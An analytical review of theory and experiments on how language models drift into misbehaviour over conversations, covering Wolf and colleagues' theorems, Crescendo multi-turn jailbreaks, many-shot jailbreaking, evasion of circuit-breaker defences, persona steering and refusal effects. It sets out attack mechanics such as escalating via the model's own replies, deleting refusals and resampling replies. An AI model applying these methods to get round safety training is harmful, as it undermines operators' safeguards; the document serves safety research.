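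It would be strange if extra turns really hurt a user who gains ground in each of them, and the conditions of the theorem don't imply that they do. The proof is stricter than necessary. It keeps every single reply within its own margin, whereas the user only needs the total to come out right, and an unusually virtuous reply can be offset by a feeble one. Given the conversation so far, the amount by which a reply differs from its average is zero on average, so these differences are uncorrelated across replies and their variances add. For $n$ replies of equal length, one margin of $\sigma\sqrt{n|a|/\delta}$ then covers the entire conversation, where the published proof uses $n$ margins of that size. The limit per message becomes

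$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}|a| + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|a|}{n\delta}} + \frac{K}{n} + 1$$

Wolf and colleagues don't take this step, but it needs no assumption beyond theirs. The next table compares the two limits, in sentences per message, for one-sentence replies.

| Replies | Published limit, K = 3.2 | Sharper limit, K = 3.2 | Published limit, K = 20 | Sharper limit, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
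| 3 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 13.8 | 2.8 |

With the sharper limit, splitting the text gives the user a small advantage even for the model in the Llama 2 experiment. A single message would need four whole sentences, but three sentences per message are enough in a conversation of about 15 turns.

### How short can the messages be?

Even the sharper limit never falls below $\frac{\beta'}{\beta}|a| + 1$, which is 2.5 sentences in this example. As the conversation gets longer, the shares of each message needed to overcome the prior and bad luck shrink towards zero, but each message must still offset the reply before it and include its own trigger. The theorem shows that a sufficiently high cap fails to stop the user, and that the sufficient height doesn't have to grow with how well aligned the model is. It doesn't show that a patient user can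 get past any cap, though Wolf and colleagues' description of their result as misalignment "with limited prompt length at each turn" could be read that way.

The message length that the theorem requires depends on how much the model writes. Chatbots often answer a short message with several paragraphs. In the earlier example of 50-token messages and 200-token replies, a message might have three sentences and a reply twelve. With β′/β at 1.5, the user would need more than 19 sentences per message for the guarantee to apply, which is far longer than the cap of a few dozen words that an operator might have in mind. Whenever β′ is at least as large as β, the theorem covers only users who write more than the model does. A user can reduce the required length by asking for brief answers, if the model complies.

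When messages are shorter than the limit, the theorem doesn't establish whether the user will succeed or the model is safe. β is a lower bound on the average evidence in a sentence from $P_-$, and β′ is an upper bound on the average evidence in a sentence from $P_+$, so the calculation assumes weak messages and strong replies. Real users may do better, because a cap limits the number of words in a message but not the strength of the evidence they carry. If a user found sentences worth +2 instead of +1, one-sentence messages would produce the same numbers as the two-sentence column in the first table and reach zero at the third message.

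Wolf and colleagues write in their discussion that "limited prompt lengths may serve as guardrails in theory". The bounds they derive are compatible with this but don't prove it. To prove that a cap protects the model, one would need the opposite kind of bounds. These would set a maximum for the evidence a user could fit into any message under the cap, and a minimum for the evidence in the replies.

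### Was β′ measured in the right direction?

The result depends heavily on β′/β, and the evidence for the value of 1.5 is weaker than it first appears. The theorem uses the divergence of $P_+$ from $P_-$, which measures how much evidence for $P_+$ there is in text that $P_+$ writes in reply to a user who is pushing it toward $P_-$. Wolf and colleagues instead measured the divergence of $P_-$ from $P_+$, on text that $P_-$ wrote.

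They had the ill-behaved stand-in produce texts of various lengths. After each text, they sampled 64 eight-token continuations from the same stand-in and averaged how much more likely the stand-in was than the chat model to write them. They averaged the results over ten texts, plotted them against text length, and took 20 as a floor for the curve and 30 as a ceiling. Since β and β′ both come from this curve, their ratio measures how much the evidence in bad text varies, not how bad text compares with aligned replies. They estimated σ from 30 samples, again using text from the ill-behaved stand-in, although the theorem calls for text from the well-behaved component.

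The direction of the divergence can greatly change the answer. For the two speakers in the first section, who differed in how often they opened with an insult, the divergences were 0.51 for the rude one and 0.37 for the polite one, so β′/β would be about 0.7. The polite speaker's figure is lower because the rude speaker is often civil too, which makes a polite opening weak evidence of who is speaking. Ignoring the margins and triggers, a user could then make net progress toward misaligning the model with messages as short as its replies.

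Suppose that the polite speaker opens with an apology half the time, the rude one does so once in a thousand times, and they are otherwise alike. An opening by the polite speaker supplies 2.76 nats of evidence on average, and one by the rude speaker supplies 0.69. The user would therefore need messages about four times as long as the replies to offset them. An aligned model's refusals may resemble these apologies, since a component that always behaves badly would almost never refuse.

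So the true ratio could be well below or well above 1.5, and the minimum message length that the theorem covers would change with it. A straightforward way to measure the ratio would be to sample replies from the chat model in the middle of a hostile conversation and compare the probabilities that the same two models assign to them.

### Short prompts in control theory

Engineers use control theory to study how far an outside input can steer a system, such as an aircraft or a power grid. The theory's basic concept is the reachable set, which contains every output that some permitted input can produce from a given starting point. In these terms, a cap on message length raises the question of whether the reachable set still contains bad replies when the inputs have to be short.

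Like Theorem 1, an early application to language models concerns what is possible with unlimited text. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) argue that a suitable prompt can steer a model into any state, "given enough time and memory". They then consider only meaningful sentences. A well-trained chatbot can reach any meaning with some small probability, which is of little use to an attacker, but under further conditions it can do so almost certainly. They add that designers can build safeguards that keep the model away from undesirable states.

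Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, do limit the prompt. They call a model $k$-ε controllable on a set of test cases if a prompt of at most $k$ tokens can produce the desired output in all but a fraction ε of them. They also prove something that Theorem 3 lacks, a condition under which no short prompt works. It applies to self-attention, the part of a language model in which the tokens of a text exchange information. For each token, a self-attention layer produces a weighted average of contributions from all the tokens it can take into account. Suppose that some of these tokens are fixed and the user controls $k$ others. Let $d$ be the size of the part of the output, computed from the fixed tokens alone, that points away from the desired result. The user's tokens have to cancel this part, and each can contribute only a limited amount $c$, which depends on the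 layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest permitted token representation. If

$$d > k\,c$$

for any of the fixed tokens, then the user can't obtain the desired output. The bound grows in proportion to $k$, so doubling the cap doubles the misalignment, in the geometric sense, that the user may be able to correct.

This is the right kind of statement for an operator who wants to know that a cap is safe, but it covers only one layer, and a language model has dozens, with other operations in between. It also rules out only one exact output, which doesn't help much when a user who wants a rude reply has thousands to choose from.

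Bhargava and colleagues found that short prompts could often control a model's next token. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed before a passage, would make a chosen token the most likely to come next. They tested Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B, all from 2023. The search succeeded more than 97% of the time for the token that actually came next in the article, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model rated most likely. When they picked targets at random from the most to the least likely tokens, the rate for Falcon 7B fell to 46%. The failures don't prove that no prompt exists, since the search might have missed it.

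Among the random targets that the search reached, the length of the prompt hardly depended on how unlikely the target token was at the start. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, α can be tiny while β is large.

However, the results transfer poorly to a chat. The search used the model's internal gradients, which users of a commercial chatbot can't see, and it could return gibberish. It only had to make the model produce a single token, and the model had no chance to resist in earlier replies. Bhargava and colleagues leave chatbots to future work.

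*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies that case and models the user as a controller who sends a message, reads the reply, and sends another. A scoring function turns each reply into a number, and the paper examines which scores the user can reach after a given number of turns. The controllable set contains the scores that the user can reach from nearly every opening of the conversation (90% of openings in the experiments).

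Since nobody can compute these sets for a real model, Cheng and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Divide the possible scores into $N$ bins and run

$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

random conversations from the same opening. With probability at least 1 − δ, they will land at least once in every bin that has a probability of $p$ or more. The proof needs no assumptions about how the model works. With two bins, safe and unsafe, δ = 0.05 and $p$ = 0.01, the formula gives 368 conversations. If none of them produces an unsafe reply, the tester can be 95% confident that unsafe replies have a probability below 1%.

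In their main experiment, they asked three small models for a story with a given formality, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each attempt, the model received an automatic message with the requested and actual scores and whether the story was too formal or too informal. After five turns, none of the models was fully controllable, although the controllable sets had grown. When the first message also contained five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable within five turns, but SmolLM3-3B did not. For the two models that succeeded, a single turn with examples achieved more than five turns of feedback without them. For SmolLM3-3B, the five turns of feedback achieved more. The models also tended to overshoot, writing too informally after feedback that a story was too formal.

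These results show that extra turns don't always make up for having less text in the first message. They don't measure how well a model resists, because nobody trains models to refuse a formal story. Cheng and colleagues also chose openings unrelated to the task, to avoid the delays that Wolf and colleagues found when earlier text conflicts with the user's aim.

A later overview, *Controllable AI* by Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), reports that in the test without examples, the controllable set of Gemma3-4B covers "barely half the output range" after five turns. It describes the rest as provably out of reach for any permitted sequence of messages. This claim is too strong if applied to what users can do, because the permitted messages all followed one template, and a score could fall outside the set merely because more than a tenth of the openings didn't lead to it. Cheng and colleagues had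 confirmed by hand that some input produces the requested scores, including the extremes of 0 and 1.

A certificate of safety would have the same limitation, because it covers the distribution of messages that the tester sampled from. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't carry over to a different distribution. An attacker picks messages because they work, and such messages may be so rare in ordinary use that even 368,000 random conversations, let alone 368, would not include one.

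## Do the model's own replies resist the user or help?

Theorem 3 suggests that conversation is a poor choice for an attacker, because every aligned reply means the user has to write more text. Wolf and colleagues' intuition is that a model asked outright for a racist statement will refuse, and that the refusal stays in the text it reads and makes it more careful for the rest of the chat. But in experiments with gradual escalation, models that refused a direct request often granted it at the end of a conversation that approached it in small steps.

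### Crescendo

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe Crescendo, the attack that made this widely known, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The user sends almost only harmless-looking messages, starting with a general question related to the forbidden subject. Each later message asks for a little more, usually by pointing to something in the model's last reply, and the user hardly ever states the goal. The researchers think the attack works because models follow patterns and attend to recent text, "especially text generated by the LLM itself". They compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who have agreed to a small favour become more willing to do a large one.

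They ran the attack by hand on ten tasks and seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, with at most four attempts per task. It succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, though in two of them a separate filter then caught the output. An automated version, in which a language model wrote the user's messages, beat earlier jailbreak methods by 29 to 61% on GPT-4 and by 49 to 71% on Gemini Pro. All of these models are now several generations old. The 69 successes show that the attack could work within four attempts, but they don't measure how often a single attempt worked.

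In most Crescendo attempts, when the model refused, the attackers reworded their message and resent it, which chat sites such as ChatGPT allowed. This removed the refusal from the history. Where a site had no editing, they started a new chat. The refusals that Theorem 3 depends on therefore had little chance to accumulate, so Crescendo's success doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Two routes to a bad reply

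Deleting refusals explains why the user loses no ground, but not how the user gains any. As in Zhang and colleagues' model, either component can give a bad reply. If their chances of doing so after the history $s$ are $p_-(s)$ and $p_+(s)$, the model's chance is

$$w(s)\,p_-(s) + (1-w(s))\,p_+(s)$$

Theorem 3 is about raising $w$. A refusal lowers it, because an ill-behaved author would rarely write one. A helpful answer to an innocent question barely changes it. If a user asks how Shakespeare's characters insult each other, a polite author and a rude one would both explain, so the explanation is weak evidence about who is writing, however long it is. Innocent questions therefore let the user avoid the penalty for an aligned reply, but they are weak evidence too, so a user who sends nothing else raises $w$ only a little.

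The other route is to raise $p_+$. After several turns about Shakespeare's insults, a request for a new one in the same style looks like the next step of the lesson, and a polite author may well write it. If $w$ is 1%, $p_-$ is 70%, and the history raises $p_+$ from 2% to 60%, the chance of an insult goes from under 3% to about 60%, even though the model's general manner has not changed.

### What the model's internal activity shows

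If Crescendo works through $p_+$, a model giving a forbidden answer should process it much as it processes an ordinary one. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Llama 3 8B and on a version hardened with a defence called circuit breakers. The researchers recorded the models' internal activity on 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful exchanges, each a single request and reply, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. It classified more than 99% of held-out tokens correctly.

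They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and kept each conversation's final, forbidden reply fixed while varying how many earlier turns the model read before it. As they added turns, the classifier labelled fewer of the reply's tokens harmful. Most of the drop usually came with the first added turn. With the full conversation, the reply lay closer to the harmless data than to the harmful. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose sharply.

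This would explain why the defence failed. Circuit breakers retrain a model so that its internal activity on harmful examples no longer resembles the original model's, while its activity on harmless examples stays the same. The change makes the model refuse harmful requests or produce garbled text. The training examples were all single exchanges. If a long conversation makes the model's activity during a forbidden reply resemble its activity on harmless examples, the defence won't be triggered. In automated tests of up to ten turns, with up to ten chances to take back a message, Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time against the ordinary model and 54.2% against the one with circuit breakers. Earlier tests with single prompts had found an average success rate of 3.8% against circuit breakers, though the comparison is loose because the attacks and judges differed. The protection also varied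 across the ten goals. For one goal, the defence cut success from 55.6% to 7.1%, while for another the rate rose.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the model wrote the earlier replies. They pasted the whole conversation into one user message, so that nothing marked the replies as the model's own. The classifier's results were almost identical, and the attack still worked for four of the five goals. In another test, they kept the model from using its earlier replies as it wrote the final one. The share labelled harmful rose clearly in some conversations and hardly at all in others. So the content of the replies can help the attacker. Russinovich and colleagues had suggested that the model also gives more weight to text because it wrote it, but there is little sign of this.

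A pasted conversation is far too long to fit under a user's message cap, and the attacker would have to write the model's replies. In a real conversation the model writes them, and the cap doesn't apply to them. With messages of 50 tokens and replies of 200, the model writes four-fifths of the history.

The study is small. It covers five conversations, all of them successes, and two versions of one 2024 model. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that the classifier may be detecting something other than harmfulness. It was trained on single exchanges, so any preceding conversation might push a reply out of the region it classifies as harmful. A useful control would be to test the same forbidden reply after a long conversation about a harmless topic, such as gardening.

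### When replies begin to help

The model's replies can also start to increase $w$. The proof of Theorem 3 treats every reply as if the well-behaved component had written it. Wolf and colleagues justify this by noting that the model is aligned at the beginning, so its first replies most likely come from that component. But each reply is drawn from the current mixture, so as $w$ grows, more replies come from the ill-behaved component and help the user increase $w$ further.

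The running total is easy to extend. Let $D_-$ be the evidence that a reply adds to the log-odds, on average, when the ill-behaved component writes it, and $D_+$ the amount it subtracts when the well-behaved one does. Let $u$ be what the user's next message adds. The average change over a turn is

$$w D_- - (1-w) D_+ + u$$

If the user adds nothing, this is zero when

$$w = \frac{D_+}{D_- + D_+}$$

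Below this tipping point, replies lower the log-odds on average, and above it they raise them. In the first section, one speaker opened with an insult half the time and the other did so one time in ten. For these two speakers, $D_-$ is 0.51 and $D_+$ is 0.37, so the tipping point is 42%. A user who adds 0.2 to the log-odds each turn lowers the tipping point to 19%.

In the previous section's table, a user with one-sentence messages lost half a point every turn, because each message added 1 and each reply subtracted 1.5. If a reply from the ill-behaved component adds 1 instead, the change per turn becomes $2.5w - 0.5$, which is positive once $w$ passes 20%. A user who somehow got past 20% could then finish misaligning the model with one-sentence messages, even though they were too short to start the process. In the Llama 2 experiment a point was worth at least 6 on the log-odds, so 20% lies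 less than a quarter of a point below zero, and the user still has to cover nearly all the distance while the replies are subtracting points.

### Replies that change nothing on average

The tipping point describes the average log-odds, not the average weight. Suppose the rude speaker in the same pair starts with a weight of 1%. The next reply opens with an insult 10.4% of the time, which raises that weight to 4.8%. Otherwise it opens civilly, and the weight falls to 0.56%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two results average exactly 1%, the starting weight.

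This is no accident of the numbers. By Bayes' rule, a reply $a$ changes the weight to $w\,P_-(a \mid s)/P(a \mid s)$. The model produces that reply with probability $P(a \mid s)$, so the expected new weight is

$$\sum_a P(a \mid s)\,\frac{w\,P_-(a \mid s)}{P(a \mid s)} = w$$

The model's own replies therefore don't change the weight on average, but they make it more extreme. If the user stopped supplying evidence and the components remained distinguishable, the weight would move towards 0 or 1, and it would end at 1 with probability $w$. Starting from a weight of 1%, that would happen in one conversation in a hundred. A quantity whose expected future value equals its current value is called a martingale, and a gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

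A user who can delete replies is no longer playing a fair game. Suppose the user's messages carry no evidence at all, but the user redoes each turn until the reply opens with an insult and keeps only those replies. Each one multiplies the rude speaker's odds by five, and three of them raise the weight from 1% to 56%. On average this takes about 24 attempts. The same model whose replies would have held the user back has now supplied all the evidence against itself. (Some of Crescendo's success may come simply from having many attempts, which is the subject of a later section.)

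### Do refusals left in the history matter?

If a refusal helps the model resist the user, leaving it in the history should make another refusal more likely. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites multilingual attack data in which the success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. But models refuse the worst requests most readily, so those attacks were probably less likely to succeed from the start. The paper also cites an experiment in which adding invented refusals to the prompt reduced attack success. This is better evidence that refusals lower the success rate, though the model hadn't written those refusals.

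Jordan tested this directly on nine models in August 2026. Every conversation ended with a mild but awkward request for the model to name, as an opinion, one institution of some kind that deserved a given criticism. In the first condition, this request was the whole conversation. In the second, the model had first answered a neutral question on the topic. In the third, it had first refused an extreme version of the request, which told it to rank every such institution and abuse anyone who disagreed. In the fourth, it had first refused an extreme request on another topic. There were 60 requests, with ten repeats per condition, and a reply counted as compliance only if two judge models both classified it that way. The table gives the compliance rates for four of the models.

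| Model | Asked directly | After a neutral question | After refusing the extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Having the model first refuse an unrelated request is the cleanest test of a refusal's effect, because the user makes no concession afterwards. This lowered compliance significantly on five models, consistent with Wolf and colleagues' intuition, but raised it by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 points on Opus 4.5. On all nine models, compliance was higher when the refused request was an extreme version of the final one than when it was unrelated. Compared with asking directly, refusing the extreme version first raised compliance by 36.5 points on Opus 5 and lowered it by 23 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

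The neutral question is harder to fit into the theory. Under the theory, a helpful answer should leave the log-odds roughly unchanged, but answering the neutral question reduced compliance on every model, by 17.8 points on average. All nine models were more compliant after refusing the extreme version than after answering the neutral question. Perhaps a dry factual answer is evidence that the author doesn't give opinions. If so, the effect of a helpful reply depends on where it leads, and Crescendo's questions, unlike Jordan's, lead towards the goal.

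Jordan explains the differences by what each refusal covers. A model that declined to rank every institution can still offer one hedged opinion without contradicting itself, but a refusal to give forbidden instructions also covers any part of them. Results from public benchmarks fit this explanation. Most of the refused requests in those benchmarks asked for something usable, such as code or instructions. Retreating to a smaller request produced no significant gain on any model, and it made Opus 5 13.3 points less willing. When Jordan had 265 such requests rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models complied every time with 263 of them.

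These results cover one family of fairly harmless requests and only one earlier turn, so they don't show what ten refusals would do. But a single β′ can't describe all models, because in some of them the effect of an unrelated refusal has the opposite sign from the one the theorem assumes.

### Can the model come back?

In 2023 an argument spread that a model can shift into bad behaviour but not back out of it. This became known as the Waluigi effect, after the malicious counterpart of the Nintendo hero Luigi. Supporters reasoned that a rude character is polite some of the time but a polite one is never rude, so a single insult rules out the polite character, while no amount of politeness rules out the rude one. They concluded that in a long enough chat the model will eventually produce an insult and stay rude from then on. As evidence, they pointed to published conversations in which Microsoft's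 Bing chatbot turned hostile and stayed hostile.

Each polite reply is evidence against the rude character, which the argument leaves out. Suppose the two characters are equally likely at first and the rude one insults the user half the time. Every civil reply halves the rude character's odds, so insults become steadily less likely. The chance of ever seeing one is 50%, not 100%. The fair-game property limits drift towards rudeness in general. For example, if the rude character starts with a probability of 1%, the chance that the model's own replies ever raise it to 50% is at most 2%. A large step towards rudeness is possible at any time, but it is rare enough to balance the many small steps away.

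The argument would hold if the model had a short memory. Suppose it could read only its last ten replies and started from the same even odds each time. After ten civil replies, the probability of the rude character would be one in 1,025. The chance of an insult would never fall below one in 2,050 per reply, so the model would eventually insult the user. If the rude character then insulted the user every time, insults would soon fill the model's memory and the polite character would never return. With a memory of 100 replies, however, the chance of an insult per reply is below one in $10^{30}$, and current models can read more than 100 replies. But real models add up evidence imperfectly, and one that undercounted many small signs of politeness would behave as if its memory were short.

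The other half of the claim, that one insult is final, holds only if the polite character never insults anyone. But fiction has many gruff characters with kind hearts, and developers can train a model to apologise after a lapse. In either case, the well-behaved component can produce an insult, so one insult does not rule it out.

Experiments give some support to a weaker form of the one-way claim. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies kept falling in conversations followed to a depth of 101, reaching 15% for one model, Gemma 4 26B, while the user's messages generally became safer. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have become safer too. One possible cause is the model's earlier concessions, which remain in the history. But part of the apparent improvement in the user's messages may not be real, because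 a message like "go on" looks safe to a judge who reads it alone, even if it asks for something unsafe in context.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, directly tested whether models recover from a user's pressure, using factual questions instead of bad behaviour. A user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer and then withdrew it. Shnaidman compared the probability the model then gave to that answer with the probability it gave in a fresh chat. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, the gap after an instruction to ignore the earlier pressure was still 50 percentage points on one benchmark and 63 on another. Across seven small open models and two benchmarks, telling the model to start afresh, retracting the claim or asking it to check its own answer restored normal behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations. Removing the pressure from the history restored it in all 14, unsurprisingly,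 since little but the original question remained. Removing only some of the turns helped but wasn't enough to restore normal behaviour.

The shift was not permanent, though. When Shnaidman left the pressure in place and added trusted evidence for the right answer, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. A bare retraction seems to be weak evidence, and strong evidence can outweigh what came before. The trusted evidence came from the benchmarks' own answers, which are about as strong as evidence can be, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a model that has become rude.

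## Do real models shift with accumulated text as the theory predicts?

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on one family of models and two traits. Later experiments cover more models and much longer texts, so we can use them to check three of the theory's predictions. The first is that bad behaviour becomes more likely as evidence for it accumulates. The second is that its probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. The third is that alignment training delays the steep rise but doesn't prevent it.

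### Hundreds of invented replies

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a single prompt with examples, sometimes hundreds, of a model behaving badly and put their own request at the end. They tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all now several generations old. The method made Claude 2.0 insult users and give instructions for building weapons. It still worked when they changed the format, style or subject of the examples.

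The effect grew steadily with the number of examples. If $p$ is the probability of the bad reply after $n$ examples, then $-\ln p$ fell roughly as a power of $n$:

$$-\ln p \approx C\,n^{-\kappa}$$

For example, if $C$ = 10 and κ = 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves $-\ln p$. The probability is 0.7% after four examples, 8% after 16, 29% after 64 and 54% after 256. Schaeffer, a co-author of the paper, notes that models often follow the same kind of law when they learn from harmless examples. The attack therefore seems to exploit a general ability to learn from examples rather than a gap specific to safety training.

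The amount of evidence clearly matters, but the simplest version of the theory doesn't predict a power law. Suppose the log-odds start at −10 and every example adds 0.5. They reach zero after 20 examples, and after 64, $-\ln p$ is below a billionth, whereas the power law above gives 1.25. So later examples must add less evidence than earlier ones. If each doubling of $n$ added the same amount to the log-odds, the odds would grow as a power of $n$, and $-\ln p$ would fall as a power of $n$ once bad replies had become likely.

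The attackers wrote both sides, so this was not a conversation in the sense used here, and the replies that normally resist the user helped instead. In the earlier example with one-sentence messages, the user lost half a point every turn. If the user could replace each polite reply with an invented rude one worth +1, the user would gain two points every turn. The attackers also ignored any message cap, since 256 examples of 100 tokens each come to 25,600 tokens. The experiment therefore tests Theorem 1, which concerns a single text of any length, but not Theorem 3. The same is true of the next two studies, in which researchers also wrote the histories. This design has the advantage of measuring the effect of the text alone, regardless of whether a model would cooperate along the way.

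### Fitting the curve

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's answers shift as examples accumulate in its context. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether a given statement was something it would say, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". The statements came from five sets of 1,000, each built around a persona that a model rarely adopts unprompted: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Before the question, the model read up to 128 other questions with answers that fitted the persona. The fitting answer was "no" for half the statements, so a model that had only learned to answer "yes" would match the persona half the time.

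They also changed the model from inside, with a technique called activation steering. They took the average internal activity for answers that fit the persona, subtracted the average for answers that don't, and added a multiple $m$ of the difference while the model was running. On their account, steering changes the prior and examples supply evidence, so the two should add up on the log-odds. In the symbols used here,

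$$L = L_0 + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\eta}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, and $L_0$, $a$, γ and η are numbers fitted to the data. With η between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before, the kind of decline that Wolf and colleagues allowed for.

Take $L_0$ = −6, γ = 1, η = 0.5 and no steering. The persona's probability starts at 0.2%, reaches 12% after 16 examples, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64, and then flattens out. Solving for $L = 0$ gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

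$$N^* = \left(\frac{-L_0 - a\,m}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\eta)}$$

The predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across the five personas, and the predicted and measured crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results, except that the correlation for Qwen's crossover points was somewhat lower, at 0.91. The 70B model's greater capability did not make it more resistant, as it began to match a persona after only a few examples, whereas the smaller models often needed more.

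The steering result is the most informative because many processes produce S-shaped curves. Here the researchers changed what the theory treats as the prior, left the text unchanged, and found that the curve moved as the theory predicts. The model needed fewer examples when steered towards the persona and more when steered away from it. This held only for moderate steering. With very strong steering, the answers approached a coin toss, however many examples the model had read. In one other model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

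The correlations make the formula look more predictive than it is. Bigelow and colleagues left out some steering strengths, fitted the formula to the others and predicted the model's behaviour at the ones left out. They used 33 strengths, so most of those left out had close neighbours on both sides. The test therefore measures how well the formula predicts behaviour between nearby steering strengths, and doesn't show whether someone could use a model's behaviour over ten examples to forecast what it will do after a hundred. The formula also describes averages over 100 random sets of examples, so behaviour in any one conversation might change more abruptly or not at all. The final question always resembled the examples, so the results don't show whether a model that answers a questionnaire like a psychopath would also comply with a harmful request.

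### Is the curve Bayesian?

*Many-shot Jailbreaking*'s power law also gives an S-shape if we plot the probability against the logarithm of $n$, so the shape alone can't tell us whether a model follows Bayes' rule. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the candidates directly. They derived a curve from Bayes' rule by assuming that all examples are equally informative. For two possible behaviours, and with some symbols changed, the probability of the next example after $n$ others is

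$$\frac{\alpha\,p_1^{kn+1} + (1-\alpha)\,p_0^{kn+1}}{\alpha\,p_1^{kn} + (1-\alpha)\,p_0^{kn}}$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of an example under the behaviour it illustrates, $p_0$ is its probability under the other behaviour, and $k$ adjusts how strongly the model updates on each example. The formula is the same as the two-author mixture. The log-odds start at $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ and rise by $k\ln(p_1/p_0)$ with each example, and the probability levels off at $p_1$.

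Arora and colleagues fitted this Bayesian curve and three alternatives to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The alternatives were two power laws and a logistic curve, none of which assumes Bayes' rule. The tests included reasoning questions, personality questions and a set of harmful requests, with 50 prompts for each combination of model and dataset and as many examples as would fit. The average error, as a share of the average probability, was 16.3% for the Bayesian curve, 16.0% for the logistic curve, and 16.4% and 16.8% for the power laws. The logistic curve's small lead over the Bayesian curve was statistically significant, but most of the other differences were not. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove that models do it.

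The Bayesian curve forecast better in a separate experiment with small models trained from scratch. When each curve was fitted to the first 5% of the data and used to predict the rest, the Bayesian curve's error was 4.9%, against 6.2% for the better power law and 8.1% for the logistic curve. But each training document was generated by one of five random processes, so the data was exactly the kind of mixture the theory assumes. Nobody knows whether ordinary text is close enough to such a mixture for the advantage to carry over.

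The S-shape therefore has good support in open models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, at least for yes-or-no questions about personas. Whether Bayes' rule produces it is still an open question. A curve that fits is useful for predicting when a model will shift, whatever the cause. But the theorems' guarantees about untested lengths depend heavily on whether Bayes' rule is the cause.

### What does alignment training change?

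A fitted curve can help separate two possible effects of alignment training. A lower prior moves the steep part of the curve to the right without changing its slope, while slower updating stretches the whole curve. Suppose the prior, α, is 1% and each example adds 0.5 to the log-odds. The probability reaches 50% after about nine examples, and the climb from 10% to 90% also takes about nine. If training cuts α to one in a million, the 50% point moves to about 28 examples, but the climb still takes about nine. If training instead slows updating so that each example adds only about a sixth of a point, the 50% point also moves to about 28 examples, but the climb takes about 26.

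Arora and colleagues fitted their curve to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour on the harmful requests and on all three personality tests. With enough examples, though, the fitted weight of the unsafe behaviour still rose close to its maximum. They conclude that tuning changed how readily the model used the behaviour but not how well it could learn the behaviour from examples. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* supports this conclusion. Schaeffer reports that extra training against the attack raised the number of examples needed but left the scaling law unchanged.

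Both results are consistent with the prediction that alignment training delays the shift but doesn't prevent it. They don't particularly support Wolf and colleagues' further conjecture that training raises β, making each piece of bad text more persuasive. But one pair of models is too little evidence to rule it out, especially since curves with other parameters fit about as well.

The length of the attacker's delay depends on how the evidence grows. The table gives the number of examples that bring the log-odds to zero under three assumptions about that growth.

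| Total evidence after $n$ examples | Prior of 1% | Prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\,n$ | 9 | 28 |
| $\sqrt{n}$ | 21 | 191 |
| $\ln n$ | 99 | 1,000,000 |

Making the behaviour ten thousand times rarer triples the length of the attack in the first row and multiplies it by ten thousand in the last. An attack that needed a million examples of 100 tokens each would take 100 million tokens, almost 800 times as much as the 128,000-token version of GPT-4o can read. Training that only delays misalignment in theory could then prevent it in practice. Bigelow and colleagues' formula resembles the second row and *Many-shot Jailbreaking*'s power law comes closer to the third, so the experiments suggest that alignment training may help more than the lengths in Theorem 1 imply.

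Training may also do more than change the prior. In the experiment with small models, Arora and colleagues continued training on text from only one of the five sources. A little of this training mostly changed the prior, but more of it also lowered the probabilities the models gave to typical text from the other four sources, so the models began to lose the behaviour itself. Larger models needed more training before examples stopped bringing the unwanted behaviour back. A second method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, altered the models' knowledge more than the first did and lowered the probabilities for text from the preferred source as well. All four curves fitted worse as training with this method continued.

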